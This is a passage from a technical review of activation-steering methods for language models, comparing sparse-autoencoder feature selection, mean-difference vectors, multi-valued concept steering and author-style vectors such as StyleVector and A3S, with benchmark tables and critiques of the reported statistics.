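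Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the main problem is how researchers select features. Descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature, and a feature that recognises something in the input need not produce it in the output. To measure the effect on the output, they first pass a feature's direction through the model's output layer and note the 20 tokens that it favours most. They then strengthen the feature while the model continues the words "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest:

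P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank, and V is the vocabulary size. A corresponding input score measures how many of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature are on the same list of 20.

In both Gemma models, features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, and features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. One feature at layer 8 responds to the word "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no visible effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Strengthening a hair feature at layer 22, which had an output score of 0.81, led the model to write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

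Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma and left out features with low output scores. The mean difference and ReFT-r1 scores in this table come from the original benchmark:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
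| Autoencoder, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |

The abstract claims a two- to threefold improvement, based on comparing the selected features with the original benchmark. Compared with the repeated run, selection improved the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and by 21 percent at layer 31. Most of the gain at layer 31 came from repeating the test, and the researchers attribute that part of the gain to different instructions or an unstable judge. Repeating the test might also have raised the scores of the mean difference and ReFT-r1, so the ranking at layer 31 is uncertain.

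The selection also removes concepts, because each concept in the test is tied to one feature. The autoencoder's average then covers only the concepts it steers well, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. A later study, *From Input to Output* (2026), avoids this problem by measuring the score at every share of concepts retained. It has a language model judge each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it changes in the output. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma, selecting features this way did 23 percent better than using all features and 30.5 percent better than selecting by output score. These figures imply that selecting by output score was about 6 percent worse than not selecting, so Arad and colleagues' method may not work for every model.

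Features with a large effect on the output are clearly better for steering, but the output score suits some attributes more than others. It relies on a feature's effect showing within 20 tokens, which is reasonable to expect for a topic like hair but not for long sentences or a habit of ending paragraphs abruptly. A concept may also be spread over several similar features. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well, so choosing only those with the highest statistical scores misses useful ones.

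### Combining autoencoders with labelled examples

A researcher with labelled texts can also use an autoencoder to improve a mean difference. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, look for features that separate the two classes reliably. They score each feature by

s = |difference in average activity| / (sum of the variances in the two classes)

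They multiply the activity of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m between 10 and 100, reconstruct the activations, and then compute the mean difference or train a probe as usual.

Because reconstruction is a weighted sum, the new mean difference has a simple form:

Δμ′ = Δμ + (m − 1) × the sum over the selected features j of Δaⱼ wⱼ

where Δaⱼ is the difference in feature j's average activity. The method does not remove noise from the mean difference so much as add a large amount of the selected features to it. The selection resembles the Fisher discriminant, which also divides differences by variances, but the features then enter with their plain differences as weights. In effect, the method chooses features the way a probe would and combines them the way a mean difference would.

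Zhao and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 50 prompts per concept. The numbers show how many percentage points steering added to the share of answers with the desired attribute:

| Concept | Probe | Probe with autoencoder | Mean difference | Mean difference with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 | 22 | 18 | 24 |
| Accepting correction | 6 | 20 | 28 | 30 |
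| Preferring immediate rewards | 14 | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 18 | 22 | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 12 | 22 | 20 | 36 |
| Sentiment of tweets | −2 | 8 | −2 | 2 |

The autoencoder helped in every case, but with 50 prompts, a gain of two percentage points is a difference of only one answer. The researchers also tried up to 35 combinations of k and m, and the best of that many settings will look good partly by chance. Only the larger gains, such as the one for political speech, are convincing, and even there the answers became slightly less relevant to the topic.

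Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared single autoencoder features with mean differences on tasks where a program can check the output. Some of these tasks, such as writing only in capitals, are closer to style than most AxBench concepts are. Xie ran the larger Gemma on prompts with and without an instruction, listed the features most active at the last token in each case, and kept those that appeared only with the instruction.

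Neither method was better on every task. For JSON answers, the mean difference succeeded 98 percent of the time and the best feature 44 percent. For lower case, the mean difference succeeded 96 percent of the time and the feature 92 percent, both better than the written instruction at 80 percent. For capitals, the feature reached 82 percent, the instruction 70 and the mean difference 66. The two methods did about equally well in most of the ten languages. When the task was to include a particular word, the most active features were almost the same with and without the instruction, so no feature was suitable for steering.

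These results weaken the argument that features are easy to inspect. The two features that produced lower case were described as relating to audio and punctuation, and the one that produced capitals was described as representing rules in user agreements. Few researchers would have picked this last feature from its description, although legal documents do contain a lot of capitals.

Xie also steered the models toward step-by-step reasoning on mathematics problems, with a strength that fell to almost nothing within about nine tokens. On one set of school problems, the best feature raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy from 6 to 19 percent, while the mean difference raised it to 13 percent. Starting the answer with the word "Since" worked almost as well as the feature, at 18 percent. In the larger model, the mean difference did better than the feature (59 against 52 percent) and about as well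 as starting with "First". Brief steering that changes the first word can be enough for reasoning, but a style usually has to last for the whole text.

### Concepts with several values

AxBench treats every concept as present or absent. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) tested concepts that can take many values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. A good representation of "animals" should make the model write only about animals, and about many different ones.

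One direction cannot always separate such values. Suppose three values have centroids at the corners of a triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Along the direction (1, 0), the second and third fall on the same point, so no steering strength can produce one of them without the other. Separating K values may require up to K − 1 directions.

Most of the ten methods in the benchmark therefore look for several directions around a central point. Steering toward the concept means picking a random point s in this region and pulling the activation toward it:

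s = b + Lz

Here b is the centre, the columns of L are the directions and z contains random numbers with an average of zero. For most methods, b is the average activation of all examples of the concept. The mean-difference version computes the difference between every pair of centroids, such as cat minus eagle, and keeps the main directions among these differences.

The researchers took activations from the position just before the model names an animal or country, in sentences that GPT-5 had written. A language model then judged the steered answers for concept, fluency and relation to the instruction, as in AxBench. A fourth score measures diversity by how evenly the answers cover individual values and broader categories, such as mammals and birds. The final score is the harmonic mean of all four:

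| Way of steering | Gemma 3, 1B | Qwen 3.5, 4B | Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Mean differences between all pairs | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Principal components | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Probe directions | 1.54 | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| One region with its own centroid | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
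| Single mean difference | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.02 |

Prompting is clearly best in the three larger models. Among the methods that use activations, those with several directions and a centre do best, and the differences between them are much smaller than the variation between concepts and datasets. Principal components, which were almost useless in AxBench, work as well as mean differences here. If all the examples are about animals, the greatest variation among them is probably between animals, so the component that failed to capture the concept in AxBench now captures it.

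The advantage of these methods comes mainly from the centre, b. When Appapogu and colleagues set b to zero, scores fell in all four models, while using 16 directions instead of one made little difference. The scores also suggest that a single direction's main problem was failing to produce the concept, rather than a lack of variety. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the single mean difference scored nearly as high as the pairwise differences on diversity (1.42 against 1.53), but much lower on whether the concept appeared at all (0.63 against 1.64).

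The test puts single directions at a disadvantage. They have no centre, so the pull moves activations toward a point near zero, where activations don't normally lie. In the sampling Appapogu and colleagues describe, the random number z is also negative half the time, which would push the model away from the concept. They also tried adding single directions in the usual way, but the model then kept naming the same few animals or countries. Adding a mean difference to the activation does steer the model toward a concept, so its main shortcoming is that it doesn't capture the choice among the concept's values.

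Values with a natural order, such as the days of the week, allow another approach. The researchers fitted a closed curve through the seven days' centroids and steered toward points on it. In the largest Gemma, this scored 1.93 and beat even prompting, at 1.87. In Llama, it scored 1.71, below the 1.81 of the pairwise mean differences. The curve did worse when the researchers fitted it without the centroids for some days.

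Some styles are more like these concepts than like a simple opposition such as formal versus informal. Literary prose has many varieties, and one author may write letters, essays and dialogue differently. A single mean difference would push every text toward the average of these varieties. The comparison is limited, though. The researchers could record the activation just before an animal's name, but a writing style has no single position in a sentence, so a researcher looking for its varieties would have to average over longer passages, which also differ in subject.

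## One author's style, separated from subject matter

If an author often writes about the same subjects, subtracting the average activations for other people's texts leaves those subjects in the style vector. Several recent studies instead subtract the activations for texts that a language model wrote on the same subjects in its default style. This removes much of the subject matter, but the resulting vector also includes general differences between human and machine writing.

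### Two contrasts for one author

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, one for how much a text is about sailing and one for how terse it is. A sailing columnist's texts average (4, 3), and texts by other authors average (0, 1). Konen and colleagues' contrast, with the other authors as the other styles, gives

(4, 3) − (0, 1) = (4, 2)

Steering with this vector adds more sailing than terseness.

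Now let a model write a neutral column on each of the columnist's subjects. These columns are also about sailing but wordier, and they average (4, 0). The contrast is

(4, 3) − (4, 0) = (0, 3)

The subtraction removes sailing from the columnist's vector, but the other authors are also terser than the model. Neutral versions of their texts would average (0, 0), which gives those authors a vector of (0, 1). A third of the columnist's vector of (0, 3) is therefore a general difference between human and machine writing, and only the remaining (0, 2) is the columnist's own style. A researcher could isolate this style by computing the same kind of vector for many authors and subtracting their average from the columnist's. The two main studies of this contrast did not do this, so their results are harder to interpret.

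### StyleVector

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, call their version of the matched contrast StyleVector. They start from a user's history, which consists of pairs of an input xᵢ and the text yᵢ that the user wrote for it, such as an article and its headline. GPT-3.5 writes a neutral text ŷᵢ for each input. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters then reads each input twice, once followed by the user's text and once by the neutral one. With h as the last token's activation at a chosen layer, the style vector is

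v = (1/n) × the sum over i of [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

The researchers added λv at that one layer for every new token. They used the mean difference because it is simple and worked well, though steering with probe weights or principal components also improved on the unsteered model.

One user often wrote headlines with a colon and phrases such as "Tips for" or "What Parents Need to Know". For an article on internet safety, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers had GPT rewrite the user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks and recomputed the vector, the new headline also ended in one. With colons removed from the old headlines, the model wrote "5 Tips to Keep Your Teen Safe Online". In this case at least, the vector clearly carried specific punctuation habits.

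Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two collections of texts by real users. The table shows ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the user's real text the output reproduces in the same word order. Retrieval adds two of the user's past texts to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains a separate adapter, a small correction to the model's weights, for each user.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | StyleVector |
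|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Reddit posts | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Product reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Titles of papers | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
| Tweets | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |

StyleVector scored highest on every task, though only barely for abstracts and headlines. The average gain over the unsteered model is about 8 percent, and most of it comes from titles and tweets. For titles, some of the gain may come from format. The unsteered model scored 0.11 on ROUGE-L, which is lower when the output contains extra words, but 0.23 on METEOR, which depends mainly on including the right ones. The unsteered model probably wrote more than a title, and a vector computed from bare titles would make that less likely.

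The method's clearest advantage is that it needs little storage and computing time. A vector takes up 0.01 megabytes per user, compared with 17 for an adapter and 0.1 to 0.8 for the stored texts that retrieval needs. Computing the vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user, while fine-tuning took 62 to 132 seconds.

The subject matter cancels better when the input contains more of it. GPT-3.5 wrote neutral versions of the Reddit posts from summaries about one-ninth as long, so it had to invent most of the details. The broad subject cancels, but details that a user mentions repeatedly stay in the vector. Zhang and colleagues also grouped users by their vectors, and they explain one group by its users' fondness for dashes. All six example headlines from that group are about American politics, so the vectors may have grouped these users by subject.

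They also trained linear probes to distinguish a user's texts from the neutral ones, and these reached an AUROC above 0.85 at every layer. A probe could do as well by distinguishing human from machine writing, so this result does not show that the model represents individual styles. A single vector also combines word choice, syntax and structure. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) treats these as separate directions.

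### StyleVector in newer models

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested StyleVector on a newer model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. For titles, the unsteered model already scored 0.388, and StyleVector raised this by only 1.5 percent, compared with 26 percent in the original study. For headlines, the gain was 16 percent, compared with 3 percent in the original study. The better of two fine-tuning methods beat StyleVector on three of four tasks.

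The subtraction clearly helps. When Chen and colleagues added a user's average activation without subtracting anything, the results were worse than with StyleVector on all four tasks, and for titles they were also worse than with no steering.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, added StyleVector to two Qwen models whose prompts already included two of the user's past texts. This raised METEOR, their main measure, by less than 1 percent on reviews and lowered it on Reddit posts. The vector seems to add little when the prompt includes examples of the user's writing.

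Both studies try to remove what is not personal from the vector. SteerX selects the tokens in a user's texts that become more probable when the model has read the user's other texts:

Δ = log P(token | other texts, task) − log P(token | task)

A language model writes a short description of the user from the tokens with a high Δ, and this description contributes to the vector. This does not separate style from subject, because subject words can also have a high Δ. For example, "mast" becomes more probable after several sailing columns. METEOR changed by between −0.4 and +2.3 percent compared with plain StyleVector.

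Chen and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder and report that its features are more robust than StyleVector to changes in the topics or text lengths in a user's history. They compute a user's overall vector by averaging each feature's activity and decoding the result. Because decoding is linear, this is the same as decoding each activation and then averaging. The vector is therefore the user's plain average activation, apart from reconstruction error, and should still contain information about the user's subjects. However, it steered better than the plain average in their tests (0.155 against 0.136 for headlines), and the reason is unclear.

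### Causal-Steer

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, avoid matched texts altogether by comparing two versions of the model on the same input. They fine-tune an adapter on formal texts, for example, with a training objective that makes the activations of formal texts similar to one another and different from those of informal texts. They then run the model with and without the adapter on each input xᵢ:

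dᵢ = f(model with adapter, xᵢ) − f(original model, xᵢ)

Here f is the output of the feed-forward part at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. They do the same with an adapter for informal texts and reverse the sign of those differences. To combine all the differences, they keep only the eight directions along which the differences vary most, then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences. Outliers affect the geometric median less than they affect an average.

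GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a scale from 1 to 10. With Causal-Steer, the rating was 2.8 when steering toward simple answers and 8.4 when steering toward complex ones. Steering with a mean difference gave almost the same range, from 2.9 to 8.0. For formality, the range was 2.2 to 8.6 with Causal-Steer and 2.3 to 6.8 with the mean difference. Three people also compared answers to 50 questions without knowing which method had produced them. They chose Causal-Steer as the best of three methods 65 percent of the time for complex answers and 59 percent of the time for simple ones.

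Comparing both models on the same input helped only modestly. Without it, the rating for complex answers fell from 8.4 to 7.9. Averaging over all tokens of the response mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues used only the last token, answers steered toward complexity scored 4.3 and those steered toward simplicity scored 4.7, so steering no longer controlled complexity. StyleVector also uses only the last token, so averaging might improve it.

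None of these tests involved individual authors, and the method may not separate an author's style from subject matter. An adapter trained on one author's sailing columns would also learn to write about boats, and dᵢ would include that subject matter even though both models received the same input. The formality and toxicity tests could not reveal this problem because Wang and colleagues took the texts from collections of matched pairs. Both styles therefore covered the same subjects, even though the method ignored the pairing.

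Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that better fits a researcher who has only one author's texts. They trained a single adapter on simple answers alone, without the objective that separates the styles. The resulting vector worked about as well in both directions, with ratings of 2.8 and 8.4. The model's default style can evidently serve as the contrast, as it does in StyleVector.

### Three abstracts per author

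Popp and colleagues applied the matched contrast to scientific abstracts, where formal conventions leave little room for personal style. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters receives an outline of a paper and must write the abstract in the style of the paper's first author, based on three of that author's other abstracts. All the papers are about AI and machine learning and date from 2022 or earlier, so no modern chatbot helped write them. One test set covers 203 authors whose other papers the researchers used for training, and another 328 new authors.

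The outlines are 400 to 500 words long, while no abstract has more than 242, so they determine the content of a neutral abstract much more closely than StyleVector's summaries do. They also hide most of the author's wording, which could reveal the style. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) studied 50 bloggers and found that prompting with a post's first sentence instead of a neutral summary inflated the baseline scores by 28 percentage points.

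To measure style, Popp and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise authors and used it to find the three known abstracts most similar to a new one. The classifier assigns the new abstract to whoever wrote at least two of the three, or to the author of the most similar one if all three authors differ. It is correct for 53.2 percent of real abstracts, compared with 0.5 percent for guessing. It is also correct for 31.0 percent of abstracts that the generating model wrote without any information about the author. Only the content of these abstracts can point to the author, so the range left for measuring style is roughly the 22 points between 31.0 and 53.2 percent.

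Another test shows how strongly the classifier relies on content. When a fine-tuned model wrote about one author's paper in another author's style, the classifier identified the intended author in only 0.3 percent of cases.

The researchers compared four ways of conveying an author's style, besides simply putting the three abstracts in the prompt:

- **Hand-made vectors** are the average difference between the activations of the three real abstracts and those of the model's neutral abstracts for the same papers. The researchers add them at layers 18 to 20 with λ = 0.875. Unlike the other methods, this one also needs outlines of the three papers.
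- **Predicted vectors** come from a small network that reads numerical summaries of the three abstracts and outputs one steering vector for each of the 36 layers. Training adjusts the network so that the steered model finds the author's real abstracts more probable.
- **Predicted adapters** come from a similar network that outputs small corrections to the model's weights at layers 18 to 20. A steering vector changes the activation of every token by the same amount, while the effect of an adapter depends on what the model is writing.
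- **Fine-tuning** trains one adapter for all authors together, with the three abstracts in the prompt.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy and how often another language model preferred the generated abstract to the author's real one:

| Method | Accuracy, 203 authors | Preferred | Accuracy, 328 new authors | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No author information | 31.0% | 97.9% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
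| Three abstracts in the prompt | 28.1% | 91.5% | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Hand-made vectors | 34.5% | 94.3% | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted vectors | 35.0% | 89.6% | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Predicted adapters | 36.5% | 91.3% | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Real abstracts | 53.2% | – | 41.5% | – |

The gains from steering are small. Compared with giving no author information, hand-made vectors gained 7 of the 203 abstracts, predicted vectors 8 and predicted adapters 11. These gains are so close that their order could easily be chance, but the order was the same for the new authors, with gains of 11, 18 and 28 out of 328, which makes it more credible. In both groups, putting the three abstracts in the prompt did worse than giving no author information.

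Fine-tuning achieved most of the possible gain, but some of that gain may come from copying. The fine-tuned model has the three abstracts in its prompt and can reuse their phrases. For each new author, the classifier uses the same three abstracts as its only examples of the author's writing, so reused phrases would raise the score.

The preference rates overstate the loss of quality. The judge prefers the model's default prose to the real abstract 97.9 percent of the time, but a perfect imitation would be indistinguishable from the real abstract and win only half the time. Successful imitation would therefore account for part of any drop. Fine-tuning did damage the text, since its rate fell below 50 percent and Popp and colleagues found frequent repetition in its abstracts, but the damage was less than the 60-point drop suggests. For the steering methods, a drop of a few points could mean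 that the text became slightly worse or slightly more human.

### Different vectors with similar scores

The hand-made and predicted vectors have almost the same accuracy, but they point in unrelated directions. The average cosine between them was −0.03 at layer 18, −0.05 at layer 19 and −0.04 at layer 20. The cosine between two random 2,560-dimensional vectors is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

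The hand-made and predicted vectors also differ in how they spread their length over the dimensions. The hand-made vectors are about as concentrated as a vector with 300 to 375 equally large entries and zeros elsewhere. The corresponding number for the predicted vectors is about 1,600. The model's own activations are even more concentrated, at about 145, so a few dimensions with very large values may account for much of a hand-made vector.

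Popp and colleagues conclude that at least two unrelated directions can convey an author's style. The vectors could still have similar effects on the output. Shafran and Geva's measurements suggest that perhaps 4 percent of a mean difference's squared length lies along directions that strongly affect the output. If two vectors of equal length were identical in that part and unrelated in the rest, they would affect the output in much the same way, but their cosine would be only about 0.04. The measured cosines are slightly negative, so this example does not exactly match what happened, but it shows that a cosine near zero does not rule out a shared effect. The two methods' similar accuracy is also weak evidence that they work equally well, since each improved on the baseline by only seven or eight abstracts.

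A researcher therefore cannot test a new steering vector by measuring its cosine similarity to an established one. The new vector may work even if the similarity is low. A high similarity may come from the difference between human and machine writing, which matched contrasts for different authors probably share, rather than from the author's style.

### Three layers or all 36

In a preliminary test on a separate set of abstracts, with λ = 1, accuracy was 36.0 percent when Popp and colleagues added hand-made vectors at layers 18 to 20 and 35.0 percent at layers 20 to 22. It fell to 2.5 percent when they added the vectors at all 36 layers. That is far below the accuracy achievable from content alone, so the abstracts were probably unintelligible or no longer about the right paper.

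The total push in that setting was about 36 style vectors instead of three, or 12 times as strong. At layers 18 to 20, a single vector is already about a third as long as the activation it is added to. When Diallo and colleagues steered emotion at all 32 layers of their model, they went no higher than λ = 0.35, or about 11 style vectors, because the text often degraded badly beyond that. Popp and colleagues used roughly three times that maximum. To match the total push of three layers, they would have needed λ = 3/36, or about 0.08. Without such a test, the collapse shows only that the push was too strong, and the other layers may still be suitable.

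Adding a separate mean difference at every layer also counts the same difference many times. The residual stream is a running sum, so the mean difference vₗ at layer l already contains much of the difference from the layer before. If later layers simply passed on what the researcher adds, it would be enough to add the new part at each layer:

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) + … + (v₃₆ − v₃₅) = v₃₆

Adding the whole of vₗ each time overshoots further with every layer.

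Predicted vectors avoid this problem because training adjusts the vectors at all layers together and can keep a vector small where a large one would do damage. They reached 35.0 percent accuracy and an 89.6 percent preference rate when applied at all 36 layers, compared with 34.0 and 97.5 percent at layers 18 to 20 alone. Predicted adapters were more sensitive to the choice of layers. Using them at all layers lowered accuracy from 36.5 to 34.5 percent and the preference rate from 91.3 to 71.4 percent.

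### One author's style or human style in general

Popp and colleagues acknowledge that their gains may reflect a general shift toward human-written abstracts. People wrote all the abstracts in the classifier's collection, so if steering makes a generated abstract more human in general, it moves closer to all of them. Its content can then determine which author it matches best, and accuracy would rise even if the vector contained nothing specific to the author. Predicted vectors and adapters have the same problem, because their training also rewards making human-written abstracts more probable.

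The study of bloggers shows that this effect could be large. On a measure of authorship similarity, pairs of texts by the same person scored 0.756 and pairs by different people scored 0.626. All four prompting methods, including those that gave the model samples of the author's writing, scored below 0.626, so their imitations resembled the author's writing less than another person's texts did.

The same effect could explain why the matched contrast did better than the contrast with other authors. It reached 36.0 percent at layers 18 to 20, against 34.0 for Konen and colleagues' method, and 35.0 percent at layers 20 to 22, against 31.0. These are differences of about four and eight abstracts. The matched contrast may have done better because it contains less subject matter. But it also contains the difference between human and machine writing, which subtracting one group of human authors from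 another cancels out.

The same doubt applies to StyleVector's gains, since headlines that sound more human may also share more words with the user's real ones. The headlines that changed with the user's punctuation are more specific evidence, but they come from a single user. Steering each text with a different author's vector would test this directly. If the scores rose just as much, the gain would not come from the individual author's style.

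## Style as several directions

An author can be terse, sarcastic and fond of capital letters, but most style vectors combine these habits into a single direction. K-Steering handles several styles at once, but it needs labelled examples of each, which few researchers have for the separate habits of one author. Two studies from September 2026 look for several directions without such labels. Tran and colleagues choose the aspects of style in advance, while *Sampling Reveals Style* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) derives them from how a model's own answers vary.

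### Rewriting a text into its opposite

Tran and colleagues call their method aspect-aware activation steering, or A3S. It rewrites a text in the style of another author, given a sample of that author's writing. The seven aspects are tone, vocabulary, syntax, narrative perspective, structure, figurative language and surface features such as capitals and emojis. For each aspect, the model rewrites the author's sample four times with the opposite quality. A funny text becomes serious, "I" becomes "she", and plain prose fills up with metaphors. With h(t) as the sample's activation, averaged over all tokens, the vector for aspect d is

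s_d = h(t) − (1/4) × the sum of h(rewrite) over the four rewrites

This is a matched contrast like StyleVector's, except that StyleVector subtracts a neutral version of the text and A3S subtracts an opposite one.

The rewrites often changed aspects of style other than the intended one. Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how much each rewrite changed six of the aspects, using 200 rewrites per aspect. It rated the intended aspect as the most changed in 98.5 percent of the vocabulary rewrites, 93.5 percent for tone and 87 percent for syntax, but only 64 percent for perspective, 51 percent for figurative language and 26 percent for structure. Random ratings would give 17 percent. Reorganising a text usually means writing new sentences, so a "structure" vector also captures a good deal of syntax and vocabulary.

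### The merging rule

The next step is to combine the vectors, which may partly cancel each other. *ORBIT* (2026) cites an earlier finding that simply adding steering vectors was "largely unsuccessful" as the number of attributes grew, and rotates activations within a joint subspace instead. Tran and colleagues adapt a rule from Du, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Competition Balancing for Model Merging*, who used it to merge the weights of several fine-tuned models. In A3S, the merged vector is

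s = the sum over aspects d of (R_d + A_d) s_d

R_d = |s_d| / (the sum of |s_j| over all aspects j)

A_d = cos(s_d, the other aspects combined)

R_d has a separate value for each dimension and is high where aspect d has a larger entry than the other aspects. A_d is a single number for each aspect and is high if that aspect agrees with the others overall. The method drops the lowest-scoring half of the dimensions.

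Suppose the tone vector is (4, 1) and the structure vector is (2, −3), so their second numbers have opposite signs. Their average is (3, −1). The cosine between them is 0.34, and the rule gives about (5.4, −2.7). The second number is half the size of the first, compared with a third in the average, so less of it has cancelled. If the second numbers had been 3 and −3, they would still have cancelled completely.

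The merged vector in this example is also almost twice as long as the average. Du and colleagues prevent this by dividing by the sum of the weights, but the formula for A3S does not include that step. At the same steering strength, the merged vector may therefore change the activations more than the average does, and a better score could come partly from its greater length.

Tran and colleagues choose the strength λ separately for each text. They reject any output that ends in repetition or does not finish, and among the rest they look for the highest value of

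λ × (length of the output) / (1 + penalty)

The penalty grows as the steered model's word probabilities move away from the unsteered model's. The search starts from the average strength that worked for earlier texts, moves up or down in steps of 0.05 until the output breaks or recovers, and then refines the result. The formula has no term for style or meaning, so the search mostly steers each text about as strongly as it can without breaking the output.

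The researchers tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two scores, both cosine similarities. For style, they compared the output with the author's sample using StyleCAV, a network trained to recognise style regardless of topic. For meaning, they compared the output with the original text using SBERT, a network trained to compare meanings. The best fixed strength for style, 0.5, gave 0.41 for style and 0.76 for meaning, while the search gave 0.48 for style and 0.69 for meaning. A fixed strength of 0.6 lost as much meaning as the search but reached only 0.39 for style, so adjusting the strength to each text helps.

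### What the aspect vectors share

Tran and colleagues compared the vectors for six aspects (all but surface) across 15 authors. The vectors all pointed in broadly similar directions, and they call the shared component an "authorship backbone". After they removed it, 60 percent of the pairs pointed in opposing directions, with perspective and structure opposed to syntax and vocabulary. The remaining vectors were on average 63 percent as long as the originals.

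Some of this follows from how the vectors are made. Every aspect vector starts from the same h(t) and subtracts a different set of rewrites. The average of the six vectors is therefore

h(t) − (the average of all rewrites)

As in other matched contrasts, this shared part includes the difference between human and machine writing, which is easy to find in activations. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on a Llama model and reached an AUROC of about 0.90 even on short texts in which a model had made only minor style changes. The probes came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 examples, and their directions were similar across datasets. *SV-Detect* (2026) looks for such directions in activations averaged over all tokens, as A3S does.

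Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the shared component may partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. Comparing the 15 authors' components with one another would help settle this. If they are nearly identical, they carry little information about any individual author.

Some opposing pairs are also to be expected. Subtracting the average from six vectors leaves remainders that add up to zero, so they cannot all agree. Removing the direction that best fits all six vectors has a similar effect, because a weighted sum of the remainders is then zero. If the remainders were equally long and otherwise unrelated, every pair would have a cosine of about −1/5, and all 15 pairs would count as opposed. Only 60 percent do, which suggests that some aspects are related, not that style aspects conflict unusually often.

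Neuroscientists argued over the same problem for a long time. Many of them remove the average signal from brain scans before measuring which regions are active together, and this produces negative correlations. Murphy and Fox (2017), who came from opposite sides of the dispute, agree in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* that the mathematics forces some correlations to be negative but does not determine which regions they connect. By the same reasoning, the opposition between structure and vocabulary is more informative than the figure of 60 percent.

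Tran and colleagues describe the 63 percent as about two-thirds of each vector lying outside the shared component, but the lengths of perpendicular parts do not add up to the length of the whole vector. A vector of length 1 with a remainder of length 0.63 has a shared part of length √(1 − 0.63²) = 0.78, which is longer than the remainder. The remainder varies widely between aspects, from 0.36 for tone to 0.83 for figurative language. The standard deviations for perspective and structure, 0.49 and 0.47, must be wrong, because a ratio that cannot exceed 1 and averages more than 0.8 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.4.

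### Whether the remainders carry style

To find out whether the remainders matter, Tran and colleagues steered with the shared component u plus a multiple m of the merged remainders:

v = u + m × (merged remainders)

The style score was 0.27 with the shared component alone (m = 0). It rose to 0.34 at m = 1 and fell to 0.15 at m = −1. The vectors at m = 1 and m = −1 should be about equally long, so the difference in their scores is good evidence that the remainders point toward the author's style and are not just noise.

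Most of the effect still comes from the shared component. The style score was about −0.20 without steering, and the shared component alone accounts for roughly 87 percent of the rise from there to 0.34. The remainders alone had almost no effect, with scores of −0.17 to −0.22. Tran and colleagues conclude that the remainders need the shared component as an anchor.

Merging adds little to the best single aspect:

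| Vector | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with neutral rewrites | 0.055 | 0.799 |
| Vocabulary | 0.310 | 0.724 |
| Structure | 0.399 | 0.750 |
| Perspective | 0.403 | 0.713 |
| Tone | 0.427 | 0.665 |
| Figurative language | 0.463 | 0.685 |
| Figurative language and tone, merged | 0.483 | 0.663 |
| Those two plus perspective and structure, merged | 0.485 | 0.694 |
| The same four, averaged | 0.442 | 0.659 |
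| All seven, merged | 0.388 | 0.713 |
| All seven, averaged | 0.396 | 0.675 |

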